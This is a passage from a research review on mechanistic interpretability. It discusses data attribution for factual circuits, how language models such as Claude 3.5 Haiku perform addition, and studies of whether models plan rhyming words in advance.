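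This is good evidence that data attribution can work for a feature, but only for fine-tuning and for a broad trait that may show up in many answers. The Texas feature has a narrower role in the Dallas question. "Dallas" has to activate it, and it then has to lead to "Austin".

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr come closer to studying that kind of connection in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). They fitted a linear formula that uses 75 features to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. They then took a single training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculated how that step would change the formula. An example can change how active the features are or how readily the model refuses when they are active, and the calculation separates these two effects.

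The same separation would be useful for Dallas, where one document might strengthen the Texas feature and another might strengthen its connection to Austin. However, the formula for refusals described the model only roughly. The formula was 64% to 70% accurate, at most 14 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. It also has no intermediate step like the Texas feature.

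In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked attention heads to kinds of text by estimating how sensitive each head was to small changes in the mix of training data. They based their estimates on many small random changes to the weights. If changes to a head that raise the model's overall loss also make a particular continuation less likely, the head probably helps to predict that continuation. The estimates distinguished the induction circuit from other heads in a 3-million-parameter model, but the researchers did not retrain the model on different data to confirm the link. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes these early results as applying to very small language models.

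### Facts and how often they appear

For factual knowledge, the most relevant evidence comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city in OLMo and GPT-J, two models with public training text. For each relation, they looked for a single linear formula

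$$o \approx Ws + b$$

that turns the model's representation of the subject, $s$, into its representation of the answer, $o$. To test a formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer.

How often this worked correlated strongly (0.82) with the average number of times the subject and answer appeared together in training. It correlated less with how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the answer appeared (0.59). In OLMo 7B, relations whose subject and answer appeared together at least 1,000 times on average nearly always had a good linear formula, even early in training. For OLMo 1B, the threshold was about 4,000 times.

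A direct association between Dallas and Austin might follow the same pattern. Researchers could look for a linear formula from cities to their state capitals, and test whether it works better for cities that often appear alongside those capitals. But a good formula alone wouldn't rule out an intermediate step, because a linear formula from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin combine into a single linear formula.

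OLMo 7B can recall a fact even when its subject and object don't often appear together in the training text. It correctly answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The linear formula worked for only 44% of these facts. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training text, so their results do not show that co-occurrence creates the linear formulas.

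None of these studies traced a factual circuit with an intermediate step back to its training documents. The nearest case is the induction circuit, which has two stages. A previous-token head first records which token came before each position, and the induction head then uses this information to find where to copy from. Chen and colleagues attributed each kind of head to training samples separately. Other researchers may have gone further, but in February 2026 Kowal and colleagues still listed circuits as a direction for future work.

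### A test for the Dallas question

OLMo 2 would suit such a test because its developers have released its training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains. Researchers would first have to train a transcoder for it, trace the Dallas prompt, and check with a swap at normal strength that the Texas features affect the answer. They could then estimate each document's influence on the Texas features, the answer, and the link between the two.

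Let $s$ be the model's support for "Austin", measured as its logit minus the average logit of the other state capitals. Let $u$ be the activity of the Texas feature, $w$ the support for "Austin" that each unit of this activity adds, and $d$ the support from the direct route. If these contributions simply add up,

$$s = uw + d.$$

Researchers can measure $u$ directly and estimate $d$ by removing the Texas feature and running the rest of the model normally. The lost support, divided by $u$, gives $w$. The influence of a document $z$ on the answer then splits into three parts:

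$$\mathcal{I}_s(z) = w\,\mathcal{I}_u(z) + u\,\mathcal{I}_w(z) + \mathcal{I}_d(z).$$

The equation holds only if all the influences use the same weights and the same Hessian, so researchers couldn't restrict each calculation to a different component, as MDA does.

Composition and a direct association predict different patterns of influence:

| What the document states | If the model goes through Texas | If the model uses a direct association |
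|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Texas | Supports the answer by strengthening the Texas feature | Has little effect |
| Austin is the capital of Texas | Supports the answer by strengthening the link | May make "Austin" slightly more likely in general |
| Dallas and Austin are connected in some way, with no mention of Texas | Has little effect | Supports the answer through the direct route |

A page stating that Dallas is in Texas should strengthen the Texas feature even if the model never uses that feature to find the capital, so the page's influence on the feature isn't enough to distinguish retrieval from composition. We also need to know whether the page supports the answer "Austin" and, if it does, whether it does so through the Texas feature.

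The second row of the table is weaker evidence than the first, since any page about Austin might make the word "Austin" more likely. Pages about Austin's music festivals would be a useful control. Researchers should also repeat the calculation with several wordings of the question, because Kowal and colleagues warn that influence on a single prompt tends to favour documents that share its words. They should test other cities too. If pages about Dallas support the right answer for Tulsa just as much, those pages are not contributing a fact about Dallas.

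### Pages that mention all three

Many pages about Texas mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, and these pages could strongly influence the answer whether or not the model composes. Suppose $u = 2$, $w = 3$ and $d = 2$, so that the model gets three quarters of its support for "Austin" through Texas. The table shows how four invented pages might change each quantity and, as a result, the answer.

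| Page | Change in $u$ | Change in $w$ | Change in $d$ | Change in support for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map of Texas that marks Dallas but not Austin | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| A list of states and their capitals | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A bus timetable from Dallas to Austin | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A guide to the cities of Texas | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The guide has by far the most influence on the answer. This ranking alone does not show whether the guide was the source of two separate facts or an example of co-occurrence.

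The simplest solution is to compare only documents that mention two of the three names. Researchers should search for the names in the sequences the model trained on, not in whole documents, since training often splits a long document into several sequences. Merullo and colleagues found that counting co-occurrences in whole documents gave slightly higher totals.

Researchers could also edit the pages that mention all three. They might replace "Dallas" in the guide with the name of a city in another country, recalculate the page's influence, and then do the same for "Texas". If the guide supports the answer only when it mentions Texas, that would favour composition. If replacing "Dallas" removes the effect but replacing "Texas" doesn't change it, a direct association is more likely. The edited pages would be less natural than the originals, so the same edits on unrelated pages would be a useful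 comparison.

Even if the documents separated cleanly, some cases would remain ambiguous. With geometric memory, a page that places Dallas in Texas could support the answer through the direct route. In the equation above, such a page would have a large $\mathcal{I}_d$ but add little through $\mathcal{I}_u$. A similar pattern could appear if the chosen Texas feature captures only part of the model's representation of Texas.

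A model may also need more than the two separate facts to learn composition. Zhang and colleagues found that their network could use a fact as the second step only if it had used that fact as a second step in training. A page that states the capital of Texas might therefore teach the model to answer when it reads "Texas", but not when it has to infer Texas from "Dallas". Questions about the capital of the state containing Houston could be better training data, because Texas is also the hidden intermediate step there.

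Karmim and colleagues found that the form of this practice also matters. GPT-2 Small still answered only 2% of the two-step questions correctly when the added training sentences all named the bridge entity, but it answered 54% correctly when they were ordinary sentences that left it out. For Dallas, a sentence of the second kind would mention Dallas and Austin but not Texas. We would also expect such a sentence to create a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the test should include two-step sentences about other Texan cities. If those sentences strengthen the link between Texas and Austin, the model has learned something from them that it can also use for Dallas.

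Researchers would still need to check these estimates by retraining. Removing every page that places Dallas in Texas would be impractical, so they could use a small town that few documents mention. They could continue training several copies of an OLMo checkpoint on the same text, except that the first copy's data would omit any statement that the town is in Texas, the second's would omit any passage that mentions the town alongside Austin, and the third's would omit the same amount of unrelated text about the town. If only the first copy lost both the Texas feature and the answer "Austin", that would be strong evidence that the model used the town's location to find the capital.

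The checkpoint would have to come from before the model learned about the town. Researchers should also follow all the copies over time, since the induction heads recovered after Chen and colleagues removed the most influential text.

### Why the methods do not join neatly

Chen and colleagues studied how a head formed, while the Dallas test starts from a finished model's answer. The head's formation and the answer can depend on different documents. The text from which the model first learned to look up a state's capital may have little influence on that answer, and a page about Dallas from late in training may have changed the answer without changing the general circuit.

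Induction heads also form quickly, so the researchers could focus on the period of about a million samples in which the heads became much stronger. But knowledge about thousands of cities probably builds up throughout training, with no obvious period to examine. OLMo 2's thousands of checkpoints would help researchers look for one.

Attribution graphs pose a further problem because their features come from a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the weight of a connection between two features depends on what the first feature writes, how the model passes this on, and what the second feature reads. With a transcoder for each layer, only the middle part comes from the language model. If researchers held the transcoder fixed and calculated how a document would change this weight, they would miss changes to the MLP that the transcoder imitates, where the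 fact that Dallas is in Texas may well be stored. The proposed test therefore removes the Texas feature in the original model instead of taking the strength of the link from the graph.

Retraining makes the same feature harder to identify, since a retrained model may represent Texas differently and need its own transcoder. Components can also exchange roles. When Chen and colleagues changed the training text for their 160M model, some induction heads became much weaker while others became stronger. A retrained model that lacks a component may therefore still perform the computation, so researchers would have to check whether any part of the model represents Texas and affects the answer.

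The example texts that researchers use to label a feature can also mislead, because they show what activates the feature, not what the model learned it from. They may not even come from the model's training data. For instance, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a public collection. The vision-language researchers chose their own data to train transcoders for Gemma 3. A page about Texas law may strongly activate a Texas feature even if the language model never saw that page in training.

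Kowal and colleagues derived and tested a simple approximation of influence that only measures how strongly each training example activates the chosen direction. It was about 20 times as fast as the full calculation and often worked well, but it sometimes failed completely when the training examples looked very different from the test questions. In the hardest case, the task was to find mathematical mistakes that made a model behave harmfully in other conversations. Lists of strongly activating texts are a reasonable place to start looking for influential documents, but they need the same checks as any other estimate.

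Errors from the two methods also compound. Suppose an attribution method's estimates correlate at 0.4 (an invented figure) with the true effects of documents on the Texas feature, and the graph predicts the effect of one feature on another as well as Ameisen and colleagues' graphs did (0.72). If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the combined estimate has a correlation of about $0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.29$ with the true effect on a later feature. Each extra step in the circuit would lower this correlation further.

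Chen and colleagues decided against adding up influence along a whole path because the result would be too noisy. With two connected heads, they could not tell whether a document had improved the earlier head directly or had influenced it through its role in the later one. The equation for Dallas avoids part of this problem by measuring the step and the link separately, but it has a single intermediate step and holds only if effects are additive.

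The choice of attribution method is another source of uncertainty. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick the method that best supports their preferred claim, and that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture. Researchers testing the Dallas question should therefore choose their methods, document groups and Texas features before they see the results. If a method based on gradients and one based on internal representations both favoured pages that place Dallas in Texas, that would be encouraging.

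Some evidence suggests that influence can reflect the circuits a model uses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues (2025) on a transformer trained to do two kinds of modular arithmetic, in which influence scores captured which circuit each example relied on. If the same were true of factual questions, the questions about Dallas and Houston should share many influential documents. But that transformer learned only two tasks, whereas most of a language model's training documents contribute to many abilities.

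Outsiders can't run these tests for the original Dallas graph, or for graphs of Gemma and Llama, because the training text isn't public. Merullo and colleagues tried to get around this by using a model's internal representations to estimate how often names appeared in its training text. On relations they had held out, about 70% of their estimates for single names were within a factor of ten of the true number. Their estimates for pairs of names were little better than guessing the average, so the method couldn't reliably show how often Dallas and Austin appeared together in a model's training text.

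## A worked case: arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95, without showing any working. The sum is so simple that the training text may well have contained it many times. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model gets the answer and found two main parallel paths.

### Two paths to 95

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates another for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 activates another for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

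The middle feature in each path is a lookup-table feature, which turns a property of the two inputs into a property of the output. The researchers conclude that, for last digits, the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people do.

The two paths give the answer only in combination. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between them. For example, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The method it used doesn't involve carrying a 1, so its explanation isn't evidence of how it did the sum.

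When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the first result may be partly a coincidence.

Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is more informative. It spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers. If Claude had also stored 36 + 59 = 95 as a single fact, strongly enough to produce the answer, 95 should have remained clearly the most likely answer. A weaker association could still exist, because the researchers set the feature to the negative of its usual value instead of just removing it.

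The lookup features may owe as much to the design of the network as to what it memorized. Before a feature's activation function is applied, its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a feature is active when $f$ is positive and responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature of this kind can recognize all sums of 5 directly from the inputs. The model first needs intermediate features for particular combinations, even if no training document listed those combinations.

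### How many sums a model could store

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so a table with 100 entries gives the last digit of every sum. The same table works for sums of longer numbers. The next table shows what it would take to store every sum whole, again assuming 2 bits per parameter. In the last column, each sum is assumed to appear once in the training text and take up ten tokens.

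| Length of the numbers | Ordered pairs | Parameters needed | Training text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 10,000 | 38,000 | 100,000 tokens |
| Up to 3 digits | 1 million | 5.5 million | 10 million tokens |
| Up to 4 digits | 100 million | 710 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Up to 5 digits | 10 billion | 88 billion | 100 billion tokens |
| Up to 6 digits | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion tokens |

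A model with 8 billion parameters could easily store every two-digit sum, so counting the possible sums can't by itself rule out retrieval for 36 + 59. At four digits, the full table would take up about 9% of the model, and the training text would have to include 100 million different sums, most of which nobody has had a reason to write down. It is therefore implausible that a model stores every whole sum from about four digits up. At six digits, writing out all the sums would take more text than OLMo 2 32B was trained on.

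Tests on long numbers can rule out stored sums almost completely. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reports that models trained specifically on addition reached 100% accuracy with numbers of up to 60 digits, although they never saw the same training example twice. Because of that specialized training, the result shows what a transformer can learn but doesn't establish how an ordinary language model adds.

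Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems that each added three 10-digit numbers. It got 86% of the digits right, and most of its mistakes were off by one. Because the model writes the answer from left to right, it has to judge how much to carry from columns it hasn't written yet. The researchers call the exact quantity behind this judgement the carry potential:

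$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j},$$

where $r_j$ is the total of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. If the only two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, then $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$, and the model should carry 1. Errors were most common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, as they would be if the model made a slightly noisy estimate and rounded it down.

Carrying was also the weaker part of the calculation. The researchers used simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the model's last layer, then recalculated each digit from the two with 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true column total raised accuracy to 90.5%, and substituting the true carry instead raised it to 96.0%.

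Qwen can't have stored answers to these problems, but it may have stored the columns, since three digits can be combined in only 1,000 ways. A model might also use one method for long sums and another for short ones, so success on 10-digit numbers doesn't prove that it composes 36 + 59. Failure would prove even less, since a model that composes short sums could still get a carry wrong in a long one.

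Some evidence seems to favour stored sums. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) reports that accuracy on arithmetic questions correlated strongly with how often a number in the question appeared in the training text. *Pythia* (2023) describes the effect as emerging in larger models.

A model could also calculate more accurately with familiar numbers because it represents them more precisely. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the precision of number embeddings explains a large share of errors in elementary arithmetic. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing common and rare sums made from equally common numbers.

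### An addition feature in a journal citation

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where an observation period starts at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicts that the period will end at minute 45.

The feature is also active just before the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. In the attribution graph for this citation, Lindsey and colleagues found five features they recognized from simple sums. These worked together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

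When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. That is the wrong year for volume 36, but its last digit matches that of 9 + 9. If Claude had retrieved the citation as a unit, it would not be obvious why changing a general addition feature would change the year this way. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction, mostly by affecting later features for the sum.

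The evidence is strongest for the last digit, because Claude could have taken "199" from the same passage, which had already cited articles from 1995 and 1996. Claude may also have memorized the date but still used the addition circuit to produce it, as Du and colleagues' model used an intermediate step for answers it had memorized. An invented journal, with its founding year given in the prompt, would be a better test because Claude couldn't have memorized any of its dates.

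The model can also perform composition in the strict sense, using the result of a sum as an intermediate step. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer by default. But because the prompt multiplies the sum by 3, these features also activate others that use the 9 to reach 27.

### Rules of thumb or trigonometry?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, rather than by memorizing sums or following a single algorithm. They studied four models, and found that in one of them, Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. It contributes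 to the answer to 226 − 68, along with neurons that follow other rules.

The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

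Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method. They found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a point on several circles at once, with a straight line for its overall size. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles:

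| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The second circle is enough in theory, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give 94 or 96. On the first circle they are 36° apart. The second circle therefore gives the approximate sum and the first gives the last digit, much as Claude's two paths do.

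In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together at the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a representation of their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the model builds that representation, but they suspect it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. A model could instead use a lookup table for this step.

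*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines this step more closely in Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer that help the model add plain numbers, hours, weekdays and months. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%.

For "six months after August", the model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted its internal state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output the sum from the months question, such as 14. Even when the model had answered the months question incorrectly, this worked in 63% of cases. So it often had the right sum but converted it to the wrong month, which is hard to explain if it had retrieved the month directly.

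The behavior of individual neurons suggests that the two accounts may describe the same mechanism. In questions about hours, one neuron combines a signal for starting times that are multiples of 5 with a signal for added hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like an entry in a table of remainders, but together with the other neurons for period 5, it produces an angle that represents the sum on that circle. Neurons that separate the two inputs this clearly appeared only in questions about times and dates, not in plain sums.

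Other work supports parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, so these properties aren't artifacts of transcoders. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that uses the same circuit for modular addition whether the prompt contains numbers or variables. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), researchers trained models on ordinary web text while pushing the models' internal arrangement of numbers toward a helix. This made the models learn addition faster, so a useful arrangement of numbers doesn't have to come from training on worked sums.

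### From memorizing to calculating

A model that calculates sums may have memorized them first. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed this change in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

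The model soon got every training pair right but did poorly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalization known as grokking. The finished model added numbers by representing them as angles, using five main frequencies.

To see when this method took over, the researchers removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier versions of the model and measured performance on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, performance improved even without them, which suggests that the model was memorizing. Over the next 8,000, the model depended on them increasingly, although its scores with the frequencies intact barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs rose only afterwards, as the model discarded what it had memorized.

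Weight decay causes this change. It constantly shrinks the model's weights during training, which favors the general method because that method needs smaller weights than the memorized table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the process as a competition between two circuits.

Language models may not go through these stages. Nanda and colleagues found no delay between learning the training pairs and generalizing when there was enough training data. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier mechanism in Pythia 6.9B. In every version they tested, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the model already depended on its rules of thumb. But their earliest version was from training step 23,000, the first they found to be good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier period of memorization.

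Even in a fully trained model, arithmetic seems to rely on some of the same weights as memorized text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* reports that removing the weight components linked to memorization from OLMo 2 7B reduced its arithmetic scores to between 66% and 74% of their original level but barely affected its logical reasoning. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The researchers leave open whether the model had memorized such problems or needed specialized components for precise calculation. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 could be one of those components.

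### A verdict for each part

| Part of Claude's circuit | Most likely explanation | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | Retrieved from a small table | Whether Claude learned it from one-digit sums or from many longer ones |
| 36 and 59 give roughly 92 | Retrieved from a table of approximate sizes, or calculated from the geometry of the numbers | Which of the two it is |
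| "Roughly 92" and "ends in 5" give 95 | Composed | Whether a weaker stored answer also contributes |
| *Polymer* began around 1960 | Retrieved | Which documents Claude learned it from |
| Volume 36 appeared in a year ending in 5 | Composed from the volume number and the founding year | Whether Claude trained on this citation and also stored its date |

Claude's training text isn't public, so outsiders can't search it for the sum or the citation. Finding "36 + 59 = 95" there would prove little about whether Claude retrieved the answer, because a model that calculates would write the same thing, as with OLMo's binomial calculation. Ruis and colleagues' estimates of document influence suggest that other models learn general procedures from worked problems, but these estimates can't show where Claude learned its addition table.

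Researchers could test this in an open model by removing every statement of 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 from its training text and retraining it. If the new model still answered 95 through the same two paths, it wouldn't have needed a stored answer. Removing the one-digit sum 6 + 9 as well would show whether the model can learn that table entry from longer sums.

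## A worked case: planning a rhyme

When a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose the word first and write a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the word first. If so, the word is an intermediate result, like Texas in the Dallas example, and the model composes the line from it.

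### Rabbit, habit and green

The researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break after the first line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit".

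To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at one position after another, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that contained no comparison and led to "habit" instead.

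They then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, Claude continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have had no features for the other words, or Claude may not always plan. The researchers also did not report how strong the injections were, so it is hard to tell how much Claude relies on these features when nobody changes them.

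### What counts as planning

Reading a future word from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the task requires no planning. Recent definitions of planning therefore depend on interventions.

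*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) requires a single feature to pass two tests. First, the planned word must be among the tokens the feature promotes most strongly. Second, weakening the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token between there and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. If the word already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense, the paper leaves the case undecided.

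Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning forward only if its representation of a word or concept causes it to write that word or concept later. They count it as planning backward only if the same representation also causes it to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the difference. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". The representation would then meet the forward condition. It would meet the backward condition only if it also led the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

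A model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article in order to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" and not "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features that do this in Qwen-3 14B. When they switched the features off, the model became less likely to write "an".

### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features passed both tests. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to words about compulsion such as "must", but the features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised.

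The same model does plan in some other tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it represented the index of that item, "1", several tokens before writing it. After the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket without writing the "1".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 first lines, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from ten families of rhyming words. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they computed a steering vector

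$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the model's average internal activity at the end of first lines with that rhyme. They added this vector at a single token. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

The words in between changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

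To test whether such words lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. In every model, the new last word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The subject of the first line therefore can't explain the whole effect, because in the steered cases that line had been written for a different rhyme.

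Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result from five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models, which normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning.

They then compared the words the model wrote with and without steering, leaving out the last word each time. While they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either set of words. Steering had changed the earlier words, but the changed words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

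The attribution graphs suggest the reason is that a Qwen-3 model usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

Some couplets showed signs of planning a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was active before Qwen-3 14B wrote "in the night". But when the researchers used such features to steer the model in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the target word and had wording that prepared for it.

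### Does the line break matter?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the position from which a model takes its rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, simple classifiers could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. To check whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal state at one position with the state from a prompt that had a different rhyme.

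For instance, they took the state from a first line ending in "fear" and inserted it into a prompt whose first line ended in "fright". If the model then finished the second line with "appear", the inserted state had controlled the rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts and generated 20 lines for each pair at every layer.

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break to choose the rhyme. At the best layer, the replacement produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). The source of the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of the information across. All the other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even when a classifier could read the rhyme at the line break.

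Maar and colleagues had found much the same. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the original Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public cross-layer transcoders. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyme, steering changed the rhyme only at or next to the final position. Steering at the line break had no effect.

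These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended some of them at the line break and let the model write the whole line. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the endings hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which kept the poem's original rhyme.

A final experiment on Gemma 2 2B did not use transcoders. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He replaced the state at the following line break, at every layer, with the state from the other poem. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. This difference could easily be chance, and the design would have detected an effect of about 1.4%. The line break contained some information about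 the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Planned item | Method | Did the line break control the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A word | Cross-layer transcoder | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A word | Sparse autoencoders | No sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | A rhyme family | Steering vectors | Mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
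| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, up to 14B | A rhyme sound | A transcoder for each layer | Not tested separately |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | A rhyme | Replacing internal states | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | A word or rhyme | Transcoders and replacing internal states | No |

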